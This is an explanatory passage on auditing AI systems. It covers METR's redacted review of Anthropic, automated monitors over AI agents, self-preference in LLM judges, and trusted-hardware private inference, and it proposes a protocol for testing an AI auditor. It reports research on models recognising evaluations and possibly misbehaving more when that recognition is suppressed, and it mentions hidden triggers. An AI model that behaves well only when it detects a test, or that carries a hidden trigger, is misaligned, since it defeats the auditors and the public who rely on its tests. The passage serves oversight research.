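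Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings before publication. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse.

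That is a serious reason, but it leaves the public, like the building companies with the software, with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. The public can still look at METR's incentives and record. METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although it depends on AI companies for access to their models. In May, METR (2026) had publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. That criticism makes METR more credible when it later agrees with Anthropic.

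Automated systems also decide most of what Anthropic's staff review. In August, a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents before they took effect and blocked roughly 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people see around 50 of them. As with verdicts that nobody appeals, the only way to estimate how many harmful actions both monitors missed is to review a random sample of the unflagged records.

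### Familiar text and familiar tests

Language models may favour text that resembles their own. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by comparing models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1 the difference was about 25 points, and GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The researchers said they had too little data to be sure of the cause, and all three models are now obsolete. More recently, Scale AI's *Advancing Frontier Model Evaluation* (2025) calls models' preference for their own output styles an obstacle to comparing the best systems, though Scale AI sells human evaluation and benefits if buyers distrust automated evaluation.

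If the arbitration software and its auditor were built on the same model, the auditor might accept the software's reading of a photograph because it would produce the same reading. Using a different vendor's model as the auditor avoids this problem, but frontier models from different companies still share many errors. Developers can also test each other's models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on one another's public models and published the results. Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI's tests had helped it learn about its models' limitations. Neither company was grading its own models, although two competitors may both prefer to avoid a dispute.

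Even an independent auditor can be misled if the system being audited behaves differently during a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

Anthropic used auditing agents to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 for behaviours such as scheming and self-preservation. In about 13 percent of the automated test conversations, the model's responses mentioned that it might be in a test. That figure excludes any tests the model recognized without mentioning it. Anthropic took the result as a sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more in some tests,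 but generally no more than earlier models had. This check was useful, but it required access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

If a target recognized half of its audits and behaved well in those, an auditor that would otherwise find 70 percent of faults would find only 35 percent. The provider can make audits harder to recognize by mixing test claims into the software's ordinary work, with realistic names, untidy scans and the usual irrelevant emails.

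### An auditor that keeps secrets on purpose

To test the corrected software on real claims, an auditor would need other customers' confidential files and access to the provider's secret model. A detailed explanation of the auditor's verdict could reveal either. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving both sides' secrets to a language model and releasing only an answer from a fixed set. The two sides first agree on the model, its instructions, the material it may receive and the answers it may give.

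In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. An AI model reads the code and the database setup, then answers YES if the storage would endanger customers in a break-in and NO if it wouldn't. A single answer can reveal very little else. But 20 well-chosen questions could distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so the two sides should limit how many the regulator may ask.

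The customers don't choose the model or the question, and only the regulator and the business are told when the model answers YES. If the model wrongly answers NO, the customers bear most of the harm and will probably never learn that an audit took place.

Shumailov and colleagues imagine an ideal version in which the model is a physical chip. Both sides could X-ray it and compare it with the blueprints, shut it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power afterwards to erase its memory. The nearest practical equivalent is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe what they call the first working version of the idea. After each run, the hardware signs the process record and the answer. The person checking supplies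 a new random number for the record, so nobody can pass off an old signature as new.

Purely cryptographic methods could hide the data without a sealed chip, but according to Duddu and He, they take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, an auditor that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning would need more than two days. The sealed chip adds less than 7 percent to normal running time.

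The researchers' prototype ran models with 7 to 9 billion weights, much smaller than a frontier model. Qwen3-8B, a model from another vendor, checked every answer for leaked secrets. The researchers chose a different vendor to avoid bias, but they used another copy of Qwen3-8B to measure how many secrets had leaked. If the first copy missed a certain kind of leak, the second would probably have missed it too.

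| What both sides must establish | How they can check beforehand | What they can't yet verify |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed model and instructions will run | Compare the hardware's signed record with the agreed files | That the chip maker's design and signing keys are sound |
| The auditor will see the real system | Have an engineer compare the submitted files with those in daily use | That nobody has held anything back, since the signature covers only what went in |
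| Only the permitted answers will come out | Read the separate program that filters the answers | That timing or power use gives nothing away |
| The auditor will keep nothing | Reset the hardware after every case | That the processors used for large models always erase everything |
| The auditor is good enough | Try it on systems with known faults and on sound ones | How it handles a fault that nobody anticipated |
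| The auditor favours neither side | Swap the parties and vary irrelevant details | That it has no hidden trigger known to one side |

The first check conflicts with the last two. In practice, both sides can fully confirm which model ran only if its weights are public. But a business that has the auditor's weights can test different ways of presenting its code on its own copy until one gets a NO. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also accept that their guarantees are weaker than a mathematical proof, since a question such as whether something "would endanger" a customer has no exact definition.

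One study tested models on a puzzle with a definite answer, whether a colouring of a network gives any two connected points the same colour. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long outdated, was right only 35 percent of the time. When it accepted a colouring it was usually right (83 percent), but it recognized only 14 percent of the correct ones. Models succeeded more often at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it themselves. An auditor should therefore leave arithmetic, such as multiplying hours by rates, to ordinary code that both the auditor and the audited party can read, and use a language model only for questions that need one.

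### Testing the auditor on the old software

The agreement already requires the provider to keep the faulty version of its software in working order, which gives the companies a cheap way to test the AI auditor. They accept the auditor in a twelfth term, on four conditions:

1. The auditor runs on a model from a different developer than the one behind the arbitration software. A construction lawyer, whom the provider pays but the companies choose, reads its test claims before it starts.
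2. It examines three versions of the software ten times each, without knowing which is which: the old version, the corrected one, and one in which an outside engineer has planted a different fault.
3. The corrected version passes only if the auditor finds the faults in both of the others in at least eight runs out of ten and reports no serious fault in the corrected one. If it reports a fault there, the lawyer decides whether the fault is real.
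4. The auditor may keep its reasoning and the other customers' files secret, but it releases its findings on all 30 runs.

The only effect of a pass is that the provider can use the software on off-site work again. If the software then flags another crew leader's hours as invented, the arbitrator cannot count the pass as evidence against that leader.
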